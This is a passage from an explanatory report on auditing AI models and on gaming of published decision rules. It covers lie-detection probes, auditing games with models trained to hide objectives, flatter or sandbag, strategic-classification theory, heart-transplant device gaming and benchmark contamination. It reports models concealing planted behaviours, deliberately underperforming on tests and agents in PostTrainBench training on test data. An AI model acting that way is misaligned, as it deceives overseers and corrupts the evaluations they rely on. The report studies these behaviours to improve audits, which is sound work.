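The third task was to detect lies by four real open-weight language models, with 24 billion to 72 billion weights each. In the main experiment, a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise got right. The table gives average AUROC scores, with the top-left figure calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17.

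| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Seeing a single hidden layer therefore helped the auditor slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company worried about trade secrets could reveal only that layer without much harming this kind of audit.

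Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Probes using only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral's model. A regulator who based an access requirement on experiments with Gemma would set it too low for Mistral's model.

A more serious problem was that the probes did worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. In one kind, a model told a user who had stated a harmful purpose that it didn't know the answer to their question. In another, it contradicted its earlier description of itself. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones, and for one kind it fell to about chance. More transcripts often lowered the scores slightly, and more access sometimes did too. The probes had probably learned partly to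 recognise when a model had been told to lie, and access to hidden layers gives a probe more opportunity to learn such shortcuts.

This weakens the case for using lie detectors in audits, at least for now. Auditors most want to catch lies that the model wasn't told to tell, and there is no set of labelled examples of these to train on. This shortage also makes trading access for data less attractive than it looks in the table. Companies could easily hand over 3,000 transcripts, but the auditor would have to know which replies were lies before training a detector.

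The experiments have other limits. All three audits were simulations, and the classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny networks with five inputs and three hidden layers, trained on synthetic data. Goyal and colleagues point out that better methods might get more from the same resources, so their scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. But their charts of how the resources combine show the best of 64 runs, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. Most importantly, access in these experiments goes no further than activations, so they can't show what an auditor gains by fine-tuning the model or reading its training data. Other experiments suggest that both can matter a great deal.

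### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model and another group, the auditors, tries to find it. Unlike researchers who use probes to look for a specified property, the auditors don't know in advance what is wrong.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective when asked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

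This game was a small experiment, with one model and four teams, though people often cite it as evidence for white-box access. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did.

AuditBench replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the auditing game thousands of times, to get more reliable results. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

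The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the most successful tool, which was a black-box tool. A second AI model wrote many varied openings of documents, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The agent also succeeded in more than 50% of runs with each of two similar tools. One had the second AI model write the first words of the investigated model's replies. The other had the investigated model write the user's side of the conversation, which sometimes revealed what it had learned in training.

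Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models trained more thoroughly against confession. One tool pushed a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. It reduced the overall success rate to 22.3% because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

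Access to the model's internals did sometimes help. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It found the bias in 8 runs with a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features, which drew its attention to regulation. But it found the bias in 15 runs with the best black-box tools.

Two other studies had similar results. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. White-box tools consistently helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but writing the start of the model's reply worked better. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the agent looked for biases planted in medical models. All three white-box methods helped it find racial bias, but altering the activations lowered its score on age bias by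 0.21.

Later results therefore don't confirm a general advantage for auditors who can read a model's activations, but they don't show that such access is useless either. The agent in AuditBench often had the evidence it needed and failed to use it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, for example, it saw features related to programming competitions but kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same tools. The planted flaws were also narrow, and flaws that emerge in ordinary training may look different in a model's internals.

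"Black-box" access in these studies also includes more than a customer usually gets. Many commercial interfaces don't let an auditor write the beginning of a model's reply or make the model speak as the user. A developer could allow both at almost no risk to its trade secrets. Judging by AuditBench, this would help more than access to activations, and it belongs near the top of any auditor's list of requests.

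The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the more thorough training against confession. With these models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. They are probably the closest in the collection to a model that conceals something competently, so an audit of this kind that finds nothing is only weak reassurance.

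Fine-tuning has a stronger record, at least for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it can so that it seems less dangerous than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged by imitating a weaker model. The other three did not sandbag, but to mislead the investigators, the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, and added layers to the third, a small model, to make it look larger.

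The investigators, known as the blue team, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they said they were confident should be deployed was a sandbagger. Their probes had correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers, but the probes also reacted to odd habits in the honest models, and the team didn't rely on them.

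The blue team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. It got two of the five right, which is still poor, but fine-tuning is more effective than that score suggests. Training on one correct worked example from a test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on that test. The team ran out of time before trying this on every model and test, and later analysis suggested that fine-tuning would probably have caught the other sandbagger too.

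Fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. For many purposes, the reason for the lower first score doesn't matter. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack only needs its best score. Taylor and colleagues caution that their sandbaggers, which the red team trained to underperform, may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag without being trained to.

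Time limited this audit as much as access did. Permission to fine-tune is of little use to an auditor without time to do it, and real audits can be shorter than this one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the UK institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What only the training records show

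The rules of the sandbagging game kept the blue team from seeing how the red team had trained the models. In a real audit, training records might have let auditors identify the sandbagging quickly, because they would have shown someone teaching a strong model to copy a weak one.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows what such records can add. It explains why the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. It became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that the habit was concentrated among people who had chosen the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

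An outsider could have got about this far by asking the same questions under each personality and counting mentions of creatures. To find the cause, OpenAI's staff examined answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning. They compared how each reward had scored answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

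The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it had been rewarded. As mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples helped spread the habit, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

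An auditor with only the weights of GPT-5.5 could have measured how often the model mentioned goblins, and perhaps found the activations associated with those mentions. But they could not have learned from the weights that the habit came from a reward for a personality OpenAI had since withdrawn. A developer who doesn't know the cause can suppress the habit but may keep rewarding it. OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool and also removed the reward from later training.

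Goblins are harmless, but a badly designed reward could encourage flattery or cheating in the same way.

Records don't replace testing, however. OpenAI had the reward rules but saw nothing wrong with them until people complained about the model's replies. An auditor searching trillions of words of training text needs some idea of what to look for, and usually gets it from the model's behaviour.

### Matching access to the question

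A rule that gave every auditor the same access would give some more than they need and others too little to do their job. Someone checking a hiring tool for bias can do so using only its outputs, while someone looking for concealed abilities needs to fine-tune the model, whether they work as an embedded evaluator or from outside. The table lists the least access that gives an auditor a reasonable chance of answering each question, assuming the developer supplies the genuine model and records.

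| Audit question | Least access needed | How good the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system favour one group on average? | Black-box, with plenty of queries | Good; in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Does the model give harmful replies in ordinary use? | Black-box | One bad reply proves that it does, but good replies can't prove that it doesn't |
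| Would the model still refuse harmful requests without its filters? | Black-box, with the filters off | Good for the requests the auditor tries |
| Does the model have a hidden habit or objective? | Black-box, including control over how replies begin; activations sometimes help | Uncertain; the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested succeeded in 58% of runs |
| Is this reply a lie? | One hidden layer, or thousands of labelled transcripts | Good for familiar kinds of lie, poor for others even with full access |
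| Did the developer return the model's real answer? | Raw scores and hidden layers, or the weights, to run the query again | Weak with scores and layers, much better with the weights |
| Does the model have abilities that it hides, or that its safeguards suppress? | Fine-tuning | Promising, though Taylor and colleagues had trouble telling hidden abilities from newly learned ones |
| Why does the model have a particular habit? | Reward rules, fine-tuning data and answers from training | Good if the auditor already knows what the habit is |
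| Did the model train on test items or illegal material? | Training data | Good for exact copies, harder for reworded ones |
| Did the developer act on problems that its own tests found? | Internal test results and documents | Depends on how complete the records are |

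## When does publishing a decision rule help people game it?

Details that help an auditor check a model can also help the people it judges game it. For example, an auditor can use a bank's scoring rule to check whether the bank treats applicants fairly, but applicants can use it to work out what to change on their forms. Banks, employers, schools and government agencies all cite this risk as a reason to keep their rules secret. AI developers who know how a test will score their models are in a similar position to the applicants, but most of the theory is about rules that judge people.

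### Strategic classification

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper opens with the example of a school that wants to admit pupils who will do well. Children from homes with many books tend to do better, so the school could use the number of books as a clue. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy many that nobody reads.

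Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives every possible profile x a verdict. Contestant sees the rule and can change the profile from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). A rational applicant picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

the value of the verdict minus the cost of the change. So an applicant who would be successful anyway does nothing. Any other applicant looks for the cheapest profile that would succeed, and switches to it if the switch costs less than acceptance is worth. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so in their version people will pay anything under 2.

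Jury wants its verdicts to be correct for the applicant's original profile. Buying books does nothing for the child, so every change an applicant makes to that profile counts as gaming in this model.

Since Jury knows how applicants will react, it can choose a rule that works well after they have reacted. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when the costs have a fairly simple form, for instance when each profile has a price and the applicant pays the difference. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Their approach also beat a standard classifier on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers had only a rough idea of the spammers' costs.

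### A worked example

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score. If nobody games it, the score equals the applicant's quality q, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with q of at least 0.5 are qualified. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and a rejection is worth 0. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming better at repaying, at a cost of 5 per unit. Raising a score by 0.2 therefore costs 1, as much as the loan is worth, so nobody gains by raising it further.

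| Real cut-off | What applicants believe | Who raises their score | Lender's errors | Cost to applicants, per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, secret | Nothing definite, so they don't react | Nobody | None | 0 |
| 0.5, published | 0.5 | Unqualified people with q from 0.3 to 0.5 | Wrongly accepts 20% of people | 0.1 |
| 0.7, published | 0.7 | Qualified people with q from 0.5 to 0.7 | None | 0.1 |
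| 0.7, secret | 0.5 | Unqualified people with q from 0.3 to 0.5 | Wrongly rejects 20% of people | 0.1 |

The cost is the same in the last three rows because, in each row, a fifth of the population raises its score by an average of 0.1, which costs 0.5 per person.

The top row supports secrecy, because the lender makes no mistakes and nobody wastes any money. But if the cut-off leaks, the second row applies and the lender lends to everyone with q above 0.3.

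Publishing a cut-off of 0.7 solves this. An applicant with q of 0.49 would have to spend 1.05 to get a loan worth 1, so they don't. Someone with q of 0.55 spends 0.75 and gets the loan. The lender ends up with exactly the right borrowers, but qualified people have paid to prove that they qualify. Their spending uses up a fifth of what the loans are worth to them. Some researchers call this the social burden of a rule that anticipates gaming. The lender has little reason to care about it because the borrowers pay for it.

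### The price of opacity

The top row of the table assumes that applicants know nothing about the rule, which is hard to ensure. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak, and that outsiders can often infer them from the decisions they produce. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study what happens when applicants infer the rule imperfectly. Applicants might learn from friends who have applied, or pool their data, as volunteers in Germany did to reverse-engineer a secret credit score.

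The lender in this study does something that sounds prudent. It builds a rule that can withstand gaming, such as a cut-off of 0.7, and then keeps the rule secret as well. Applicants respond to their own estimate of the rule, f̂. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

the lender's error rate when people respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. In the table, this is the bottom row minus the row above it, or 0.20 − 0 = 0.20. Qualified people with q between 0.5 and 0.7 think they are safe, so they do nothing, and the lender turns them down.

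Estimates closer to the real cut-off of 0.7 than 0.5 don't necessarily reduce the lender's errors. Suppose applicants believe that the cut-off is 0.69. Everyone with q between 0.5 and 0.69 raises their score to 0.69, and the lender rejects them. It also rejects the people between 0.69 and 0.7, who saw no need to raise their scores. The lender still wrongly rejects 20% of the population, although the applicants' estimate gives the wrong verdict for only 1% of unaltered scores.

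This is a simple example of the main result of Ghalme and colleagues. People who change their profiles do no more than they have to, so they cluster at the cutoff, and a small mistake about where it is can affect all of them. In the paper's model, the lender would have accepted the affected people if it had published the rule.

Overestimating the cut-off does less harm here. If people thought it was 0.71, only those with q between 0.5 and 0.51 would give up, and the lender would wrongly reject 1%. Real applicants also differ in where they think the cut-off is, and cautious ones aim higher than they think they need to. But an applicant with q close to 0.5 has little room to aim higher, so people who are only just qualified are still the most likely to be wrongly rejected.

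In experiments by Ghalme and colleagues on a large set of loan requests, keeping the rule secret disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. A lender that keeps its rule secret to be fair to honest applicants may therefore favour people with more connections.

The price of opacity can also be negative. For a cut-off of 0.5, fully effective secrecy produces no errors and publication produces 20%, so the price of opacity is −0.20. The theory therefore doesn't show that secrecy always backfires. Secrecy is most dangerous when the decider has raised the cut-off to allow for gaming.

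A lender that knew what applicants believed could do even better. If everyone thought the cut-off was 0.5, the lender could set the real one slightly higher and reject all the applicants who had bunched at 0.5. But this would work only until applicants found out.

### Repeated decisions

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that judges people one at a time and can change its rule each time. If it hides its current rule, as universities often do when they publish last year's cut-off scores but not this year's, applicants respond to a weighted average of its past rules, with each earlier rule counting γ times as much as the one after it. The researchers assume that some rule would make no mistakes, and ask how many mistakes the decision-maker might make before it finds a good one.

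Hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) or about k, depending on the situation. Here k is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10. If applicants with 20 different backgrounds could all produce the same CV, k is 20.

The reason for k is that hiding the rule also hides information from the decider. When the rule is public, an applicant with no chance of success leaves their profile alone, so the decider sees the real one and can learn from it. When the rule is hidden, applicants have to guess, and some change their profiles in vain. The decider sees a profile that could have come from any of 20 backgrounds, so it can't tell which kind of person it misjudged.

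These are worst-case results for deciders that don't randomise, and a typical decider may do much better. They also assume that people who can't see the rule will still try to game it, whereas defenders of secrecy usually have in mind people who would give up. The assumption seems right for university admissions, where families follow the cut-offs closely, but less likely to hold for a decision that most people face once and never discuss.

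### Gaming and real improvement

The applicants described so far spend money to look better without being better. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives an example where applicants may actually improve. Car insurers often charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. If the course only tends to attract careful people, having taken it stops predicting safe driving once careless drivers enroll for the discount. But if the course teaches people to drive safely, those drivers also have fewer accidents, so the insurer's prices stay accurate and it pays out less.

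The same is true of the lender. Suppose raising your score makes you better at repaying by the same amount, perhaps because you can only raise it by paying off debts. With a published cut-off of 0.5, people with q between 0.3 and 0.5 still raise their scores to the cut-off, but now doing so makes them qualified. The lender makes no errors, and 70% of the population is qualified instead of 50%.

If only half of each rise is real, the best cut-off is 0.6. Everyone with q of at least 0.4 can reach it, and they all end up with a quality of at least 0.5. So the lender needs to know how much of each rise will be real to set its cut-off. Its old records may not help, because they describe people who weren't responding to the rule. Shavit and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that finding a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what, which is notoriously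 difficult from past observations alone.

Their solution is for the decider to experiment by publishing different rules, possibly to different groups, and observing how people respond and what happens to them afterwards. An insurer could offer one group a discount for taking a course and another a discount for driving a safer car, then compare accidents. The method assumes that outcomes depend linearly on people's features and that the decider eventually sees the outcomes. It also requires publication, since people can't respond to a rule they don't know about.

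Shavit and colleagues look for decision rules that serve each of three aims: producing the best outcomes, predicting outcomes most accurately, and revealing their true causes. They show that one rule can't always do all three, so a decision-maker may have to choose. A teacher, for example, may care more that a test gets pupils to learn the material than that it ranks them correctly.

### When publication helps the decider

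*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that an employer can gain from publishing its rule even if applicants then game part of it completely. In the model, the employer can't see who is talented, so it judges applicants by their education and one other trait. Education makes people more productive and is easier for talented people to get. The other trait is more common among talented people but has no effect on their work, and applicants could acquire it with almost no effort if they knew what it was.

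In one example that fits the model, 40% of applicants are talented. The wage is 1, a talented worker produces 2, an untalented one produces 0, and education adds 0.5 to either one's output. The clue appears in 80% of talented applicants and 20% of the others. Education costs talented people 0.5 and everyone else 1.2.

If the rule is secret, talented applicants already have an 80% chance of a job, so education isn't worth 0.5 to them and nobody gets any. The employer hires everyone who shows the clue. Of all applicants, 32% are hired and earn it 1 each, and 12% are hired and lose it 1 each, so its average profit is 0.20 per applicant.

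If the employer publishes the rule, every applicant acquires the trait and the clue becomes worthless. Talented people then have to get an education to stand out, which isn't worthwhile for the others. The employer hires the 40% who are educated and makes 1.5 on each, for a total profit of 0.60, three times what it made when the rule was secret.

Whether publication helps depends mainly on what it does to people's education:

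- It always helps if it leads talented people, and only them, to get an education, as in this example.
- It helps if everyone gets an education as a result and education raises productivity enough. If education cost the others 0.9 instead of 1.2, they would all get one, and the employer would hire everybody for a profit of 0.30. In this case education has to add more than 0.4 for publication to pay.
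- It never helps if people's choices about education stay the same, or if the only people who change their minds are untalented. If education cost everyone more than the wage, for example, the employer would lose its clue, get nothing in return and stop hiring.

A more accurate clue can make publishing the rule more attractive to the employer, even though the employer has more to lose. When the rule is secret, talented people have less reason to get an education if the clue is more accurate.

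Applicants often lose when the employer gains. In the example, wages minus the cost of education fall from 0.44 to 0.20 per applicant, because fewer applicants get jobs and those hired have paid for an education. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the employer prefers transparency, applicants would be better off without it, even though people usually demand it on their behalf.

The model is deliberately simple, with two kinds of people, two features and an employer that can't be fooled about education. But it gives decision-makers a reason to check, before refusing to publish a rule, whether the secret clue is letting people neglect something that matters more.

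### Is gaming sometimes an excuse?

In these models, everyone knows that the decider wants accurate decisions. The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg doubt that real deciders always do. In a profile by NYU Law, Strandburg recalls their feeling that "sometimes this gaming argument was being used as an excuse".

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game a rule only in a narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about it. It depends on how closely the rule's inputs follow what the decider really cares about, how easily people can alter those inputs, and whether altering them leads to wrong decisions. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, turn this into four conditions, all of which must hold before a disclosure can seriously increase gaming:

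1. The rule relies on stand-ins that are loose enough to leave some room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change in their favour.
3. Changing them costs people less than they gain.
4. The change doesn't make people any more deserving of the decision they want.

Many disclosures fail at least one of these conditions. Applicants can't change their age, the data a company used to train its model, or the outcome it trained the model to predict. When a rule combines hundreds of inputs, applicants may not be able to tell which changes would help. The driving course fails the fourth condition if it really teaches people to drive.

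The 2026 article adds an argument about deciders' motives for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg treat deciders as agents who act on the public's behalf but have interests of their own, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Secrecy can help deciders hide a careless or biased rule. It can also save them work. For example, an office that pays benefits may not want people to learn how to qualify, because it would have more claims to process.

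### Error profiles

Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with a decider's error profile to find out whether it is hiding something. The profile gives the rates of false positives (people who get a loan, job or benefit they don't deserve) and false negatives (people who deserve one but don't get it), for the whole population and for each social group. Publishing these rates doesn't show people how to get a loan.

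When someone games a decision rule, it accepts a person it should have refused, which is a false positive. But people can also use what they know about a rule to avoid its mistakes. If a hiring model marks women down, a qualified woman whom it would wrongly reject, a false negative, can be correctly accepted by removing signs of her gender from her CV. The table summarises what Cofone and Strandburg infer from each kind of profile.

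| Error profile | How believable is the fear of gaming? | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind, in every group | Usually not very, since an accurate rule tends to measure something people can't fake | Publish, unless the decider can explain why the rule is unusually fragile; trade secrets may justify some limits |
| Many errors of both kinds | Hardly at all, because the rule is already so unreliable | Publish extensively |
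| A moderate number of both | Possibly, but people could just as well use the information to correct errors | The decider must explain why gaming is more likely |
| Moderate, mostly false positives | Doubtful, since the decider already tolerates undeserved acceptances | Ask the decider to justify the imbalance |
| Moderate, mostly false negatives | More believable, though many wrongly rejected people would benefit from disclosure | Ask the decider to justify the imbalance |
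| Moderate, and worse for some groups than others | Possible, but bias is the greater worry | Presume in favour of disclosure, if necessary to an oversight body only |

Cofone and Strandburg use PredPol, a program that predicted crimes for police departments, as an example of what can go wrong. Depending on the type of crime, between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms. They suggest that police complained about missed crimes but not about false alarms, and that the people it wrongly flagged had no say.

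### Can an accurate rule be easy to game?

The most serious objection to this scheme is that deciders measure their errors while the rule is still secret. The lender with a secret cut-off of 0.5 makes no errors, but only because nobody is trying to beat its rule. Cofone and Strandburg would presume from this record that it can safely publish the cut-off. If it did, a fifth of the population would immediately get loans they shouldn't have.

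Cofone and Strandburg argue that accurate rules usually depend on something hard to fake. Suppose a charity wants to hire people who care about community service. Volunteering ten hours a week for five years is good evidence of that, and hardly anyone would do it just to get the job. A single ten-hour stint is easy to fake, but it would be poor evidence even if nobody faked it, because people volunteer briefly for all sorts of reasons.

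They allow for exceptions. If only gang members use a certain hideout, being seen there is excellent evidence of belonging to the gang, until the gang learns about the rule and moves. They think such cases are rare, and want the decider to explain why its rule is one of them.

The article gives examples but no data on how rare they are. Machine learning makes the problem more likely, because a model uses any clue that worked in the past, whatever it would cost to fake. But a model with hundreds of weak clues is hard to game one clue at a time. An error profile can't show how easy a model is to game, because it contains nothing about costs. The four conditions are more useful here because the third covers costs directly. A regulator should ask the lender what it would cost a typical rejected applicant to qualify, and compare that with what the loan is worth.

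A similar objection applies to bad rules. An employer might use a crude filter to cut 10,000 applications to 500 before reading them. The filter makes many mistakes, so Cofone and Strandburg would see little harm in publishing it. But if all 10,000 applicants then learn to pass, the employer is back to reading all of them. Cofone and Strandburg accept that crude filters are sometimes justified, but they give little weight to this problem.

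They also concede the central point, that a secret rule people could game is sometimes the best society can do, because a better one would be too difficult or expensive. The rest of their argument still matters. The decider should have to show that a better rule is impractical, and even then the danger comes from applicants, so it has no bearing on whether an auditor should see the rule.

### Differentiated disclosure

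Cofone and Strandburg therefore recommend differentiated disclosure, which means showing different information to different audiences. For the lender, it might work like this:

- The public would see the error profile, the share of each group that gets a loan, where the training data came from and how well it represents the population. It could also see the rule's purpose and any inputs that applicants can't change.
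- Independent auditors, an expert agency or a court would see the details that people could exploit, such as the exact cut-off, under a duty of confidentiality.
- If the early disclosures raised questions that the lender couldn't answer, it would have to reveal more.

Error profiles can be hard to produce. A lender doesn't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can only estimate its false negatives. Cofone and Strandburg respond that a decision-maker who can't estimate a rule's errors at all shouldn't use it for important decisions, and that anyone can still count how many people in each group get a loan.

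They acknowledge that the auditors and agencies may have their own interests, as METR does in wanting developers to invite it back, and that it matters who pays them. Confidential disclosure also helps applicants less. An auditor can find out that a rule is unfair to a group, but someone wrongly refused a loan still doesn't know what to correct. Keeping the lender's rule secret from applicants can also bring back the price of opacity.

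### Heart transplants after 2018

The United States allocates scarce donated hearts by a public rule. In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes the rule, replaced its three priority tiers with six. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* explains that most patients had been in the top tier, and that the new rule aimed to put the most urgent first. To judge urgency, the rule relied heavily on which device was keeping the patient alive.

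Patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that helps a failing heart, went into the second-highest tier. Stable patients with a durable implanted pump, which lets people leave hospital, dropped to the fourth. But doctors choose which device a patient gets. In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) report what they call the device game: the share of patients who waited for their transplant on a balloon pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9% after the change.

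All four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions plausibly hold. The device is a loose guide to urgency, the doctor can change it, a heart is very valuable, and using a balloon pump doesn't increase a patient's need for a heart. Using the pump has downsides, but the patient bears many of them, because it can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to other organs.

Doctors seem to have responded to the rule. Ran, Chung and Anderson (2021) note in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy* that transplant centres listed significantly more patients with devices in the top two tiers than expected. Temporary devices also became more common at transplant centres but not in cardiac intensive care units at other hospitals, so a general change in medical practice is unlikely to explain the increase.

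It is harder to say how much of the response was gaming. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of the effects of the change, notes that balloon pumps are easy to use and let some patients walk around while they wait. A doctor might also choose one for a patient who truly needs a heart quickly, now that an implanted pump means a longer wait. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that, among urgent patients who weren't on a heart-lung machine, fewer died or deteriorated while waiting after the change, and about as many survived for three years after a transplant. These patients also showed more signs of severe illness, which counts against the idea that hospitals simply moved healthier patients up the list. The study lists better technology as well as the new rule among its explanations, so the figures can't show what would have happened if no one had chosen devices to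 game the rule.

The rule-makers had tried to prevent abuse. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, by Parker, Chung and colleagues, reports that the 2018 policy required evidence of cardiogenic shock (a heart too weak to supply the body) for some patients listed with particular treatments. In December 2023 the network's board considered a proposal, OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023), to change the requirements for balloon pumps and similar devices in the second tier.

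Anagnostides and colleagues think doctors still have too much room to game the rules. They suggest giving less weight to features that doctors control, and auditing hospitals at random and penalizing those that can't justify using a device. They also discuss replacing the tiers with a continuous score. In Hardt's model, random audits raise the cost of a change, while a continuous score reduces the reward, because a slightly different treatment no longer moves a patient up a whole tier.

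None of these proposals hides the rule, and hiding it probably wouldn't work, because hospitals know which devices their patients have and which patients get hearts. They would soon work out the connection.

Another part of the transplant system is less transparent and gives decision-makers more discretion. The regional organisations that distribute organs may skip the queue if they judge that an organ would otherwise go to waste, and Anagnostides and colleagues describe the threshold as opaque and subjective. The share of kidneys allocated this way rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023, mostly to the benefit of better-off patients. The number of discarded organs also rose, which makes it doubtful that the organisations needed so much discretion to prevent waste. Federal officials began to scrutinise the practice in 2025, and the rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026.

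## How do developers and models exploit tests they have seen?

Raising an AI model's test score can take much less effort than gaming the transplant rules, which requires a doctor to put a patient on a different device. A developer can train the model on the test questions, sometimes without knowing it, or test many versions of the model and report only the best result. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, even if its developer doesn't want it to.

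### How test questions get into training data

People copy published test questions and answers into forums, papers and code repositories, so a developer can collect them without visiting the test's website. Old tests are the most exposed because the copies have had longer to spread. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks, 137 of which have stale code repositories, so probably no one is replacing their leaked questions.

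Contamination can also happen in fine-tuning, where developers choose the examples themselves. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports a suspicion that developers are getting high scores on SWE-bench, a programming test, partly by choosing training examples that closely resemble its tasks. A search for copied text would miss most of these examples.

AI agents can also exploit tests. Solanke describes PostTrainBench, which gives agents limited computing power and has them fine-tune a model. Some agents trained the model on test data, and some downloaded a model that someone else had already fine-tuned. As developers hand more of their training work to agents, a company could train its model on test data without any employee deciding to.

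Keeping test questions off the web doesn't stop a developer that has them from training on them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI paid for it, then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. Branford and Kraft say that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft give no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to check.

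### How much contamination raises a score

Suppose a model can really answer 60% of the questions in a test. Three in ten of the questions have leaked into its training data, and it gets 95% of those right. Its score is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 95% = 42% + 28.5% = 70.5%,

which is 10.5 points too high. (This assumes that the leaked questions are about as hard as the others.)

Weaker models gain more from leaked test questions. With the same leak, a model that can really answer 40% of the questions scores 56.5%, while one that can answer 90% scores 91.5%. This shrinks the measured gap between them from 50 points to 35, so contamination distorts comparisons even when every model has seen the same leaked questions.

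The example also shows why overlap rates are worth publishing. A reader who knows only the 70.5% score and the 30% overlap can calculate the model's minimum score on clean questions by assuming it got every leaked question right. Out of every 100 questions, that leaves 40.5 correct answers among the 70 clean ones, or about 58%.

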